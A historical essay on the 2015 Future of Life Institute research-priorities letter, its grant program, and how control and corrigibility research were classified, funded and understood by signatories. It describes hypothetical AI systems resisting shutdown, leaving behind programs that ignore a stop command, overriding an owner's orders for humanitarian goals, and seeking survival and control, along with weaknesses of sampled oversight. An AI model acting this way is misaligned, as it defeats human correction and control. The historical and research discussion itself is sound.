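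The remaining questions include how OpenCog and Sigma, two projects to build general AI, could fail, and whether known instabilities in deep learning carry over to agents trained by reinforcement learning. A more directly useful question is how easily people could read a system's goals and beliefs from the outside, since this would help them decide when to intervene. The subsection is mostly about choosing a design that won't need correcting, and it doesn't cover how people would stop or change a system once they decided to intervene.

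### What the survey puts elsewhere

The survey places goal stability, which means keeping an AI's goals the same while it improves itself, under validity. Goal stability is in tension with corrigibility, because a system that firmly preserves its goals is hard to correct if those goals are bad. The survey avoids an outright contradiction by discussing goals that are already desirable, but someone still has to know that the goals are desirable.

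The survey lists containment, tripwires and detecting intent to deceive under security. Its most practical questions about shutdown are in the part on tripwires, rather than under control. They cover what a machine should do automatically to shut down safely, what should happen afterwards, and how a standard interface could stop every part of a distributed system. The last question is close to the problem of successors that keep running after the original agent has stopped.

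### Where the money came from

Musk promised \$10 million soon after the Puerto Rico conference. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reproduces the announcement of the winners, in which Musk explained that leading AI researchers were saying AI safety was important and that he agreed.

The institute's call for proposals used the four headings from the priorities document. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) quotes the list, which keeps the formal definition of control but omits the question about fixing a badly built system. Under law and ethics, the call also included the question of whether some autonomous systems must remain under meaningful human control, so both engineers and lawyers could apply for money to study control.

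The charity evaluator GiveWell then ran the Open Philanthropy Project, the program's second funder. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Musk's contribution to this round was capped at \$6 million. Nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that good proposals would go unfunded, so they added \$1,186,000, bringing the total to about \$7.2 million.

The extra money also solved an accounting problem. The institute had to spend Musk's \$6 million at a rate of \$2 million a year for three years, but some projects lasted only one year. If half of the first year's money had gone to one-year projects, only \$1 million of work would have continued into each of the next two years, leaving \$2 million unspent.

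The institute announced 37 awards totalling about \$7 million on 1 July 2015, though its later archive page, the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives \$6.5 million. It held back the other \$4 million of Musk's donation for whichever areas turned out to be most promising. The smallest award was \$20,000. The largest was \$1.5 million, as Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reported, and went to a policy centre at Oxford and Cambridge under Bostrom. The other 36 averaged roughly \$150,000.

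Finalists received advice, based on expert reviewers' comments, that proposals for less than \$100,000 were more likely to succeed. GiveWell thought this pressure on budgets may have led some strong applicants to withdraw, and may partly explain why the winners included little work on deep learning. In hindsight, this gap was unfortunate, since most of the systems people now worry about use deep learning.

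The program also involved many of the people who had worked on the priorities document. Dewey helped to run the program, and Russell won an award. Dietterich, Rossi and Roff, who had commented on the draft, also won awards. GiveWell's staff attended the review panel's final meeting and thought the panel judged proposals on their quality, but the staff disclosed many social and professional ties of their own to applicants.

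### Sorting the awards

The table in the Future of Life Institute's *\$11M AI safety research program launched* gives an investigator, a title and an amount for each award, but not one of the four headings, so any sorting is partly a matter of judgment. The rule here is that an award counts as control if its main aim, going by its title and any published summary, is to keep people able to supervise, stop or change a system that is already running. Awards on law, economics, forecasting or policy stay outside the four headings unless human control is their main subject. These are typical examples:

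| Heading | Awards |
|---|---|
| Verification | André Platzer on verifying physical machines that use AI; Ramana Kumar on formal verification of reflective reasoning |
| Validity | Russell and Owain Evans on learning human values; Dietterich on systems that notice unfamiliar situations; Benja Fallenstein of MIRI on aligning very capable systems with human interests |
| Security | Benjamin Rubinstein on evaluating the security of machine learning |
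| Control | Heather Roff on autonomous weapons and meaningful human control; Wendell Wallach on control and responsible innovation in autonomous machines; Paul Christiano on counterfactual human oversight |
| None of the four | Bostrom's policy centre; Michael Webb on the economic effects of AI; Katja Grace's forecasting project, AI Impacts |

Roff's award was about \$137,000, Wallach's \$180,000 and Christiano's \$50,000. Together they come to about \$367,000, or 5% to 6% of the total, depending on which total one uses. Validity received far more than any of the other three headings.

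Control's share of the funding depends on the rule used to classify projects. If only computer science projects count, Christiano's award is the only one left, because Roff and Wallach mainly study ethics and policy, and the share is under 1%. Even Christiano's award is doubtful, because GiveWell grouped it with Russell's and Evans's projects as work on learning values. The share would rise to about 9% if all of Fallenstein's \$250,000 counted as control, since corrigibility was one of the topics on MIRI's agenda.

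On any of these counts, very little money went specifically to the problem of machines that resist being switched off. This doesn't show that the reviewers thought the problem unimportant, because GiveWell could not publish the rejected proposals and there may have been hardly any on the subject. Only a few people had worked on it by early 2015, most of them at MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute.

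### What the control awards produced

Roff took up the question of how to define meaningful human control, which the priorities document had left open. In April 2016, she and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote a briefing paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. They argued that such control needs predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the people using it, the chance to act and intervene in time, and someone who is accountable. This definition is more useful than the phrase alone because a government can check a weapon against each item. But an engineer couldn't formally prove that a weapon meets it, because it doesn't specify how much time or information is enough.

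Wallach's project brought AI researchers together with ethicists and policy experts in workshops held through the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. The workshops mainly produced recommendations on how companies and governments should oversee AI.

Christiano's idea was the closest to engineering. A machine makes nearly all its decisions alone, and a person reviews a small random sample, which the machine learns from. If the machine can't predict which decisions the person will review, it has a reason to make each one as if it will be reviewed. This would save a lot of human attention, but it would work badly for rare disasters. If the machine makes 10,000 decisions a day, one of them disastrous, and a person reviews 1% of them, it will take 100 days on average for the person to review a disastrous one.

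Christiano developed the idea mostly in blog posts. In 2017, he and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. The method is related to the idea, but crediting it to a \$50,000 grant would overstate the grant's role.

Some of the most relevant work on shutdown came from a grant that falls under validity. The institute partly funded research by Russell's group on how machines could learn what people want. In 2016, the group published a model of a robot that lets a person switch it off because the robot is unsure of its goal.

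Open Philanthropy reviewed the program after a year and a half and found its success somewhat hard to assess, because its main purpose was to help the field grow. By then Dewey was Open Philanthropy's program officer for risks from advanced AI.

### The proposal "Corrigibility in AI systems"

Russell also sought funding for corrigibility itself, in a proposal he wrote with Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI. It was not part of the 2015 program. MIRI's copy refers to "CLTC priorities", presumably those of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, and lists the Future of Life Institute as a separate funder of Russell's related work. They probably wrote the proposal between March 2015, when LaVictoire joined MIRI, and summer 2016, when the first milestone was due. It is unclear whether the center funded it.

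They asked for \$200,000 over two years, more than half of the combined total that the three control awards received. Of that, \$135,000 was for a postdoctoral researcher who would do most of the work. The researcher would first develop a model of agents that are part of the world they act on, since the usual models place the agent outside it. The next stage was to prove theorems about when such an agent can be corrigible, and the last was to write small programs demonstrating both corrigible and incorrigible agents.

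The first stage was meant to deal with cases that were still speculative in the 2015 paper on corrigibility. In one, an automated scientist that runs on many computers shuts down when told to, but leaves behind other programs that ignore the command and keep running the laboratories.

The proposal also describes an "idealist" problem, in which a robot has learned that people want less suffering in the world, so it ignores its owner's latest instruction and travels to a distant country in a humanitarian crisis. The robot's values may be admirable, but it isn't corrigible. This is a better test than a robot that dumps dirt on the carpet, because the robot, rather than its owner, might be right. Russell and LaVictoire still wanted the owner to keep control, provided that the robot could confirm who was giving the order and that nobody was coercing that person.

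### The 2017 landscape

By January 2017, Richard Mallah had expanded the list into a much larger one, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, for the Future of Life Institute's next conference, Beneficial AI 2017. The new list draws heavily on the priorities document, two MIRI agendas and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. It keeps the original four headings, with validity renamed "validation", and adds a fifth, "foundations", for open problems in mathematics and philosophy.

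Mallah kept correction under the heading of control, in a part called "Computational Deference" that covers corrigibility, interruptibility, utility indifference and the transfer of control between people and machines. The last item spans both halves of the 2015 heading, since Mallah describes it as relevant over both short and long timeframes. But the part takes up only about one page, compared with roughly four on oversight, which is also under control, and nearly twenty on validation.

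Several related topics moved:

| Topic | Companion survey | 2017 landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Control | Control |
| Domestic goals | Control | Validation |
| Steep discounting of the future | Control | Validation |
| Goal stability | Validity | Foundations |
| Containment and tripwires | Security | Security |

Mallah explained the new boundary by saying that a system's control over itself, including reliable decision-making, belongs under validation, while its operators' control over it belongs under control. This is clearer than anything in the 2015 documents, but he didn't apply it consistently. Utility indifference changes a system's own incentives, so by his rule it should be under validation. He also put "error-tolerant" agents, which have to accept correction even if they could prevent it, under validation, but put corrigibility, which is nearly the same thing, under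 control.

He also called goal stability a prerequisite for corrigibility, although the two had seemed to conflict in the survey. His claim makes sense if one of the stable goals is to let people correct the system, because a system that lost that goal while improving itself would no longer let people correct it.

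## What the signatories took the document to mean

Thousands of people signed the open letter, and it is unclear what most of them thought they were supporting, especially regarding machines that resist being switched off. Some gave explanations in articles and interviews over the next two years, but these differ a lot.

### What a signature committed anyone to

The signatories of the letter, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, mainly agreed that research on making AI robust and beneficial is worthwhile and that some of it can start now. The letter doesn't mention shutdown or superintelligence. Someone who thought only one project was worth starting, such as verifying the software in self-driving cars, could have signed it.

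In the letter, the signatories call the contents of the attached document examples of research directions "that can help maximize the societal benefit of AI". Read strictly, this means that every example can help, including the work on corrigible systems. But people who sign a letter don't usually vouch for every item in an attachment. Even the strict reading commits the signatories to very little, because a project can help without deserving much money or attention.

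The number of signatures doesn't show how signatories understood the document either. The Future of Life Institute says it verifies every published signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each one. These checks confirm that people signed, but not which parts of the attached document they had read.

### Who signed

The first signatories were mostly specialists, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described the first 70 or so as AI scientists and AI safety researchers. Within days almost anyone could sign, and the writer of Gizmodo's report on the letter mentioned having done so. By the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter, titled *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, it had nearly 7,000 signatories, who described themselves as students, artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals, as well as computer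 scientists.

The magazine also printed about 110 of the earliest names. Comparing them with the citations in the document gives an uneven result:

| Part of the document | Cited authors on the printed list | Cited authors not on it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term verification | Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig | Everyone else, including the seL4 team |
| Short-term security | Nobody | Everyone |
| Short-term control | Nobody | Hexmoor, McLaughlan, Tuli, Parasuraman, Sheridan, Wickens |
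| Long-term security | Nick Bostrom, Roman Yampolskiy | Nobody |
| Long-term control | Omohundro, Bostrom, Shanahan, Wissner-Gross, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky, Armstrong, Hibbard, Horvitz, Selman | Freer, Hammond and his co-authors, Chalmers |

All four authors of "Corrigibility" are there. The eleven people in the last row also appear on the institute's own list of prominent signatories.

The simplest explanation for the missing names is that the organizers first asked the people they knew. The absences probably don't reflect any objection to the document, since almost all the researchers cited on near-term verification and security are missing too. A researcher who timed drivers in simulators had little reason to hear about the letter in its first days, and may well have signed later. The few specialists in near-term problems who did sign early include Heather Roff, whom the document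 cites on human control of weapons, and Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, whose warning about unsafe agents introduces the four headings.

The overlap limits what the signatures can show about long-term control. It isn't surprising that eleven people supported a document that cites their own work. Support from leading researchers with no such stake, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, would be more informative, but signing the letter didn't require them to take a position on shutdown.

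### Reliability first

Bart Selman, who was fourth on the list and had contributed to both texts, played down superintelligence the most. In mid-January he spoke to Popular Science for *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which reported that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press while raising near-term concerns. Selman said superintelligence was one possible worry, but "it's not that big of a worry for us".

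He did think researchers should make sure that systems with fairly general goals don't achieve them in dramatically unexpected ways, a problem the document calls validity. He saw studying runaway AI as a project for "a few people", who would first have to define the problem. He compared them to physicists who calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster.

Selman's doubts were mostly about scaling. Computer scientists know of many problems that a machine could solve in principle but not in practice. If each extra variable doubles the work, for example, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables. He also thought there might be fundamental barriers to computers becoming great programmers or mathematicians. AI systems have since become very good at both, so these barriers were weaker than he suspected. His point about scaling still holds for problems where the work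 doubles with each variable.

Other signatories also wanted to reassure people. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, told *Popular Science* that the organizers wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines. She was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. She objected to the coverage rather than the subject, and later researched whether trained systems would avoid shutdown. Francesca Rossi told *New Scientist* that everybody should know that AI researchers were thinking seriously about such concerns.

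The second and third signatories listed are Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Eric Horvitz, a former president. Two weeks after the letter appeared, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, treated talk of machines threatening human survival as an anxiety of the kind new technologies naturally produce. In the full statement they described doomsday scenarios as closer to science fiction than to fact, but added that much work remained on programming errors, cyberattacks and machines that take instructions too literally.

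Dietterich still held this position in March. Stauth (2015), in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, reported that Dietterich considered mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks more realistic risks than machines running amok. But Dietterich welcomed Elon Musk's \$10 million for safety research, which he expected to support important work.

By October the two men had a longer list of risks. The five in *Rise of Concerns About AI* match parts of the priorities document closely:

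| Risk | Nearest part of the priorities document |
|---|---|
| Bugs in AI software | Verification |
| Cyberattacks | Security |
| The "Sorcerer's Apprentice", a machine that follows an instruction too literally | Validity |
| Shared autonomy, in which control passes rapidly between people and machines | Short-term control |
| Effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth | Economics |

For the third risk, they imagined a self-driving car that reaches the airport "as quickly as possible" by driving at 125 miles an hour. For the fourth, they pointed to airline accidents in which pilots misunderstood the situation when they took over from the autopilot. They thought AI could help by predicting when a person will need to take over and giving them the critical information beforehand.

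None of the five is a machine that resists being switched off. But the article also urges computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control "via any pathway", even if they judge the risk to be very small and far in the future. For example, an autonomous program with access to weapons, financial markets or equipment that makes biologically active molecules could be especially dangerous without careful supervision, even if it is fairly stupid.

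Dietterich and Horvitz therefore supported both halves of the document but ranked them, which the document doesn't do. A considered article written nine months later is much better evidence of their views than their signatures are. It is less clear whether they had become more concerned since January, because their January statement was part of a public debate about doomsday and the article was for other computer scientists.

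### Taking the long-term half seriously

Russell, the first name on the list, was more worried. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a collection of such statements, quotes a short argument from his website. He says the field had worked for over 50 years on the assumption that more intelligence is better. He then reasons that AI is likely to succeed, that "unconstrained success" brings huge risks as well as huge benefits, and that researchers should therefore ask what they can do now to avoid the risks. His concern was what happens if engineers succeed in building what they wanted, rather than bugs that stop them from doing so.

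Musk said in a video announcing his donation that some possible outcomes were so severe that civilization might not recover. He and Selman had signed the same letter, yet within a few days of each other they gave nearly opposite accounts of how much superintelligence mattered.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford and another early signatory, described a different way of losing control. In comments that GiveWell published in August 2015, he suggested that people could lose the ability to understand complex autonomous systems or intervene in them, which would matter most if those systems took over functions of government or the economy. For example, if one system scheduled a city's electricity, trains and hospital staff, its operators might leave it running even if it didn't resist shutdown, because they couldn't predict what else would stop. The 2015 argument about shutdown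 doesn't cover this case, since the difficulty comes from people's dependence on the system, not from the system's goals.

### Signing and doubting

LeCun was the eleventh signatory. In February 2016 he wrote on Facebook that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely, and at least a few decades away if there was any risk at all. He argued that robots could take over the world only if engineers made many stupid mistakes at once, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off.

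LeCun took it for granted that a machine should have an off switch, and he thought a competent engineer would provide one. Here he agreed with the letter but disagreed with the attached document's suggestion that building an off switch for a very capable machine might be hard. He and Russell argued about the same point in 2019.

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, had also signed. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), he wrote that he and Bostrom agreed with LeCun's estimate of a few decades, and that nobody he knew of was worried about malevolent machines. The worry was that machines would pursue useful subgoals with harmful side effects.

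Muehlhauser quoted Russell's explanation of how this can happen. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often set the others to extreme values. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has ten fan speeds, collects 5 grams of dirt a minute for each step up, and gets a point for every gram. It will always run at speed ten, because noise doesn't affect its score. Speed six might suit the family far better, but the robot would earn 20 fewer points a minute. The robot isn't malevolent, and the designer's only mistake was to leave noise out of the objective.

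Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected mainly to the publicity. Bloomberg reported in February 2015 that he thought the press coverage was unfairly damaging the reputation of AI research. In 2016 he asked AAAI fellows when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never.

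Etzioni published the results under a headline saying that experts do not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. But the survey question was about when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and three-quarters of the fellows expected it eventually. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had not addressed the explanation of the risk that had made Bostrom's book influential. The survey results are also compatible with the priorities document, which says only that the probability of such systems is not negligible.

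Toby Walsh, the twentieth signatory listed, had milder doubts. On 16 January, Walsh (2015) described the letter in *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* as a call to focus research on AI's benefits while avoiding the pitfalls. Two years later, in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, he called Musk alarmist. Most of the 300 leading researchers he had surveyed thought that machines as smart as people were at least 50 years away, so he didn't think the problem needed immediate attention.

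Another of Walsh's reasons for not worrying much was that a healthy research community was already working on safeguards and would probably have them ready in time. This is slightly at odds with his first reason, because the safeguards will only be ready if somebody considers the problem worth working on now. He had helped such work himself by editing the proceedings of the January 2015 workshop for which Soares and his co-authors wrote "Corrigibility".

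### Hawking, Musk and the headlines

Few newspaper readers had heard of Dietterich or Selman, but most had heard of Stephen Hawking and Musk. On the list *AI Magazine* printed, Musk is 37th and Hawking 46th. The editor said the names were in order of signing, but colleagues from the same institution mostly appear together, which suggests that somebody arranged them.

Press coverage led with Hawking and Musk. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015), from 12 January, quotes the letter's phrase about AI doing what people want and includes a joke in the subheading about machines enslaving us. Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* quotes Hawking's remark from December 2014 that AI could "spell the end of the human race" and Musk's earlier description of it as humanity's "biggest existential threat", neither of which appears in the letter.

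The BBC's headline, "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", was wrong, because the signatories had recommended expanding research. A calmer report from the same day was headlined *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015).

At least one news report picked up the document's fourth heading, control. According to a subheading in Techyes' *Elon Musk and scientists agree*, the letter warns that people need to maintain "meaningful control". The phrase is in the attached document, not the letter, and first appears there in a question about weapons. Readers who saw it under Musk's name, in a report that also mentions his fear of a *Terminator*-style future, probably didn't think of something as ordinary as a driver taking over the steering.

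Popular Science accused journalists of lying about the letter, and pointed out that neither the BBC nor the technology site CNET had quoted the researchers who helped write it. The complaint was fair about the letter itself, but the article also described the fears about superintelligence as one section of the companion document, written for an extreme minority of researchers. Half of the document is about the long term, and it devotes more words to long-term control than to any other topic in computer science. When Musk announced his donation, the magazine added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence immediately.

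Most people who signed after 12 January presumably heard about the letter through the coverage or social media, so some of them may have thought they were signing a warning about machines taking over, though the text contained no such warning.

### The "anti-AI" charge

The priorities document doesn't name the people who had called its agenda "anti-AI", but Russell and Tegmark answered one such critic, Robert Atkinson, at the end of 2015. Atkinson was president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. His report probably came out too late to have prompted the complaint in the magazine version.

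Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, attributed three claims to him:

1. The people promoting the agenda are Luddites and "AI detractors".
2. An arms race in autonomous weapons is nothing to worry about, and trying to stop it would harm AI research and national security.
3. Research on keeping AI safe in the long term is unnecessary, and may reduce funding for AI.

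They answered the first claim partly by citing famous names. If Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Bill Gates and Musk are Luddites, they wrote, the word has lost its meaning. This answers the insult well but is a weak argument, since inventors can be wrong about the dangers of an invention. They also wrote that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda in two open letters, the second of which opposed offensive autonomous weapons. The number of signatures on the January letter is not enough to establish that by itself, because it includes artists and filmmakers, and signing did not mean supporting every item on the agenda.

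On weapons, Russell and Tegmark pointed out that biology and chemistry had flourished despite bans on biological and chemical weapons. They had an even better answer to the third claim: investment in AI had grown during the two years of public debate about its risks, and had just included a billion dollars for OpenAI, much of it from one of the alleged Luddites. There was no sign of the damage Atkinson feared, though the field might have received more money without the debate.

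They also argued that long-term research could protect AI from a backlash. The hardest questions might take decades to answer, and meanwhile a smaller loss of control, like the "Flash Crash" on the stock market, could damage public confidence. Their stated goal was to make sure AI research could continue, not to slow it down.

### Whether the agreement was real

The broad wording was at least partly deliberate. According to the same Bloomberg report, Tegmark circulated the letter to find common ground between people who considered superintelligence a serious threat to humanity and people like Etzioni. A sentence about off switches would have lost him some signatures, but it is hard to think of an AI researcher who would disagree that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

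GiveWell was also unsure whether the signatories saw themselves as supporting research on loss of control. If they did, GiveWell thought this was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they didn't, people who were well placed to examine the question had signed without engaging with it, which GiveWell also found concerning.

The two conclusions can't both be about how likely the danger is. Let $R$ be the claim that the danger is real, and $E$ the claim that the signatories meant to endorse research on it. Then

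$$P(R) = P(E)\,P(R \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(R \mid \text{not } E)$$

Suppose GiveWell starts out 20% confident in $R$ and thinks $E$ has a 50% chance of being true. If learning that $E$ is true would raise its confidence to 30%, then learning that $E$ is false must lower it to 10%, because the two must average 20%. But the value of additional research can go up in the second case, since experts who haven't examined a problem are more likely to have missed something. This is probably what GiveWell had in mind, and it is a reasonable argument for a charity looking for neglected causes.

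There was also some agreement. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted computer scientists to study loss of control, though they judged the risk to be very small. Selman wanted a few people to work on runaway AI, and Walsh was glad that others were doing so. People can support the same research for different reasons. A bank that has to explain its lending decisions and a researcher who fears deception could both want software whose reasoning people can read.

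The case for research on verification, validity and security depends much less on one's view of superintelligence than the case for research on long-term control. A proof about an operating system is useful whatever one thinks of superintelligence, while research on utility functions that give a machine no reason to avoid shutdown is useful mainly to people who expect machines capable of resisting it. The signatories who explained their views mostly agreed that long-term control should be studied, but they didn't agree on how likely or urgent the problem was. The 2015 grants are consistent with this, since very little of the money went specifically to control.

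### Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Russell since then

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, often called the godfathers of modern AI, were next to each other on the 2015 list. By June 2023 they disagreed openly. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the risks and was warning of a "nightmare scenario", and that Bengio felt "lost" as AI began to look like a threat, while LeCun was still optimistic.

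In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, but LeCun did not. The statement names both subjects that the 2015 letter avoided. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2015 assurance that nobody wanted to slow research, although Russell described the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

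The three who signed did not all recommend the same kind of control. In August 2025 Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that capable AI agents will soon acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to gain more control, which is essentially the argument in the 2015 document. He didn't think people could keep much smarter machines submissive, and suggested giving the machines something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. In the document's terms, he had largely given up on control and was relying on validity. If the instinct turned out to be wrong, people might be unable to correct it.

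Bengio's main idea was to avoid building agents. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit working on a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. He wanted to use it to check the actions AI agents propose and block dangerous ones, a more specific role than the question-answering oracle had in the companion survey. That December he told *The Guardian* that people must be able to switch AI systems off, which was partly why he opposed giving the systems legal rights.

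LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta until 2025 and, according to Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*, is now executive chairman of AMI Labs. He replied that Hinton's suggestion was a simplified version of his own long-standing proposal. He wanted engineers to build AI systems that can only act to achieve the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. The first two guardrails he mentioned were submission to humans and empathy.
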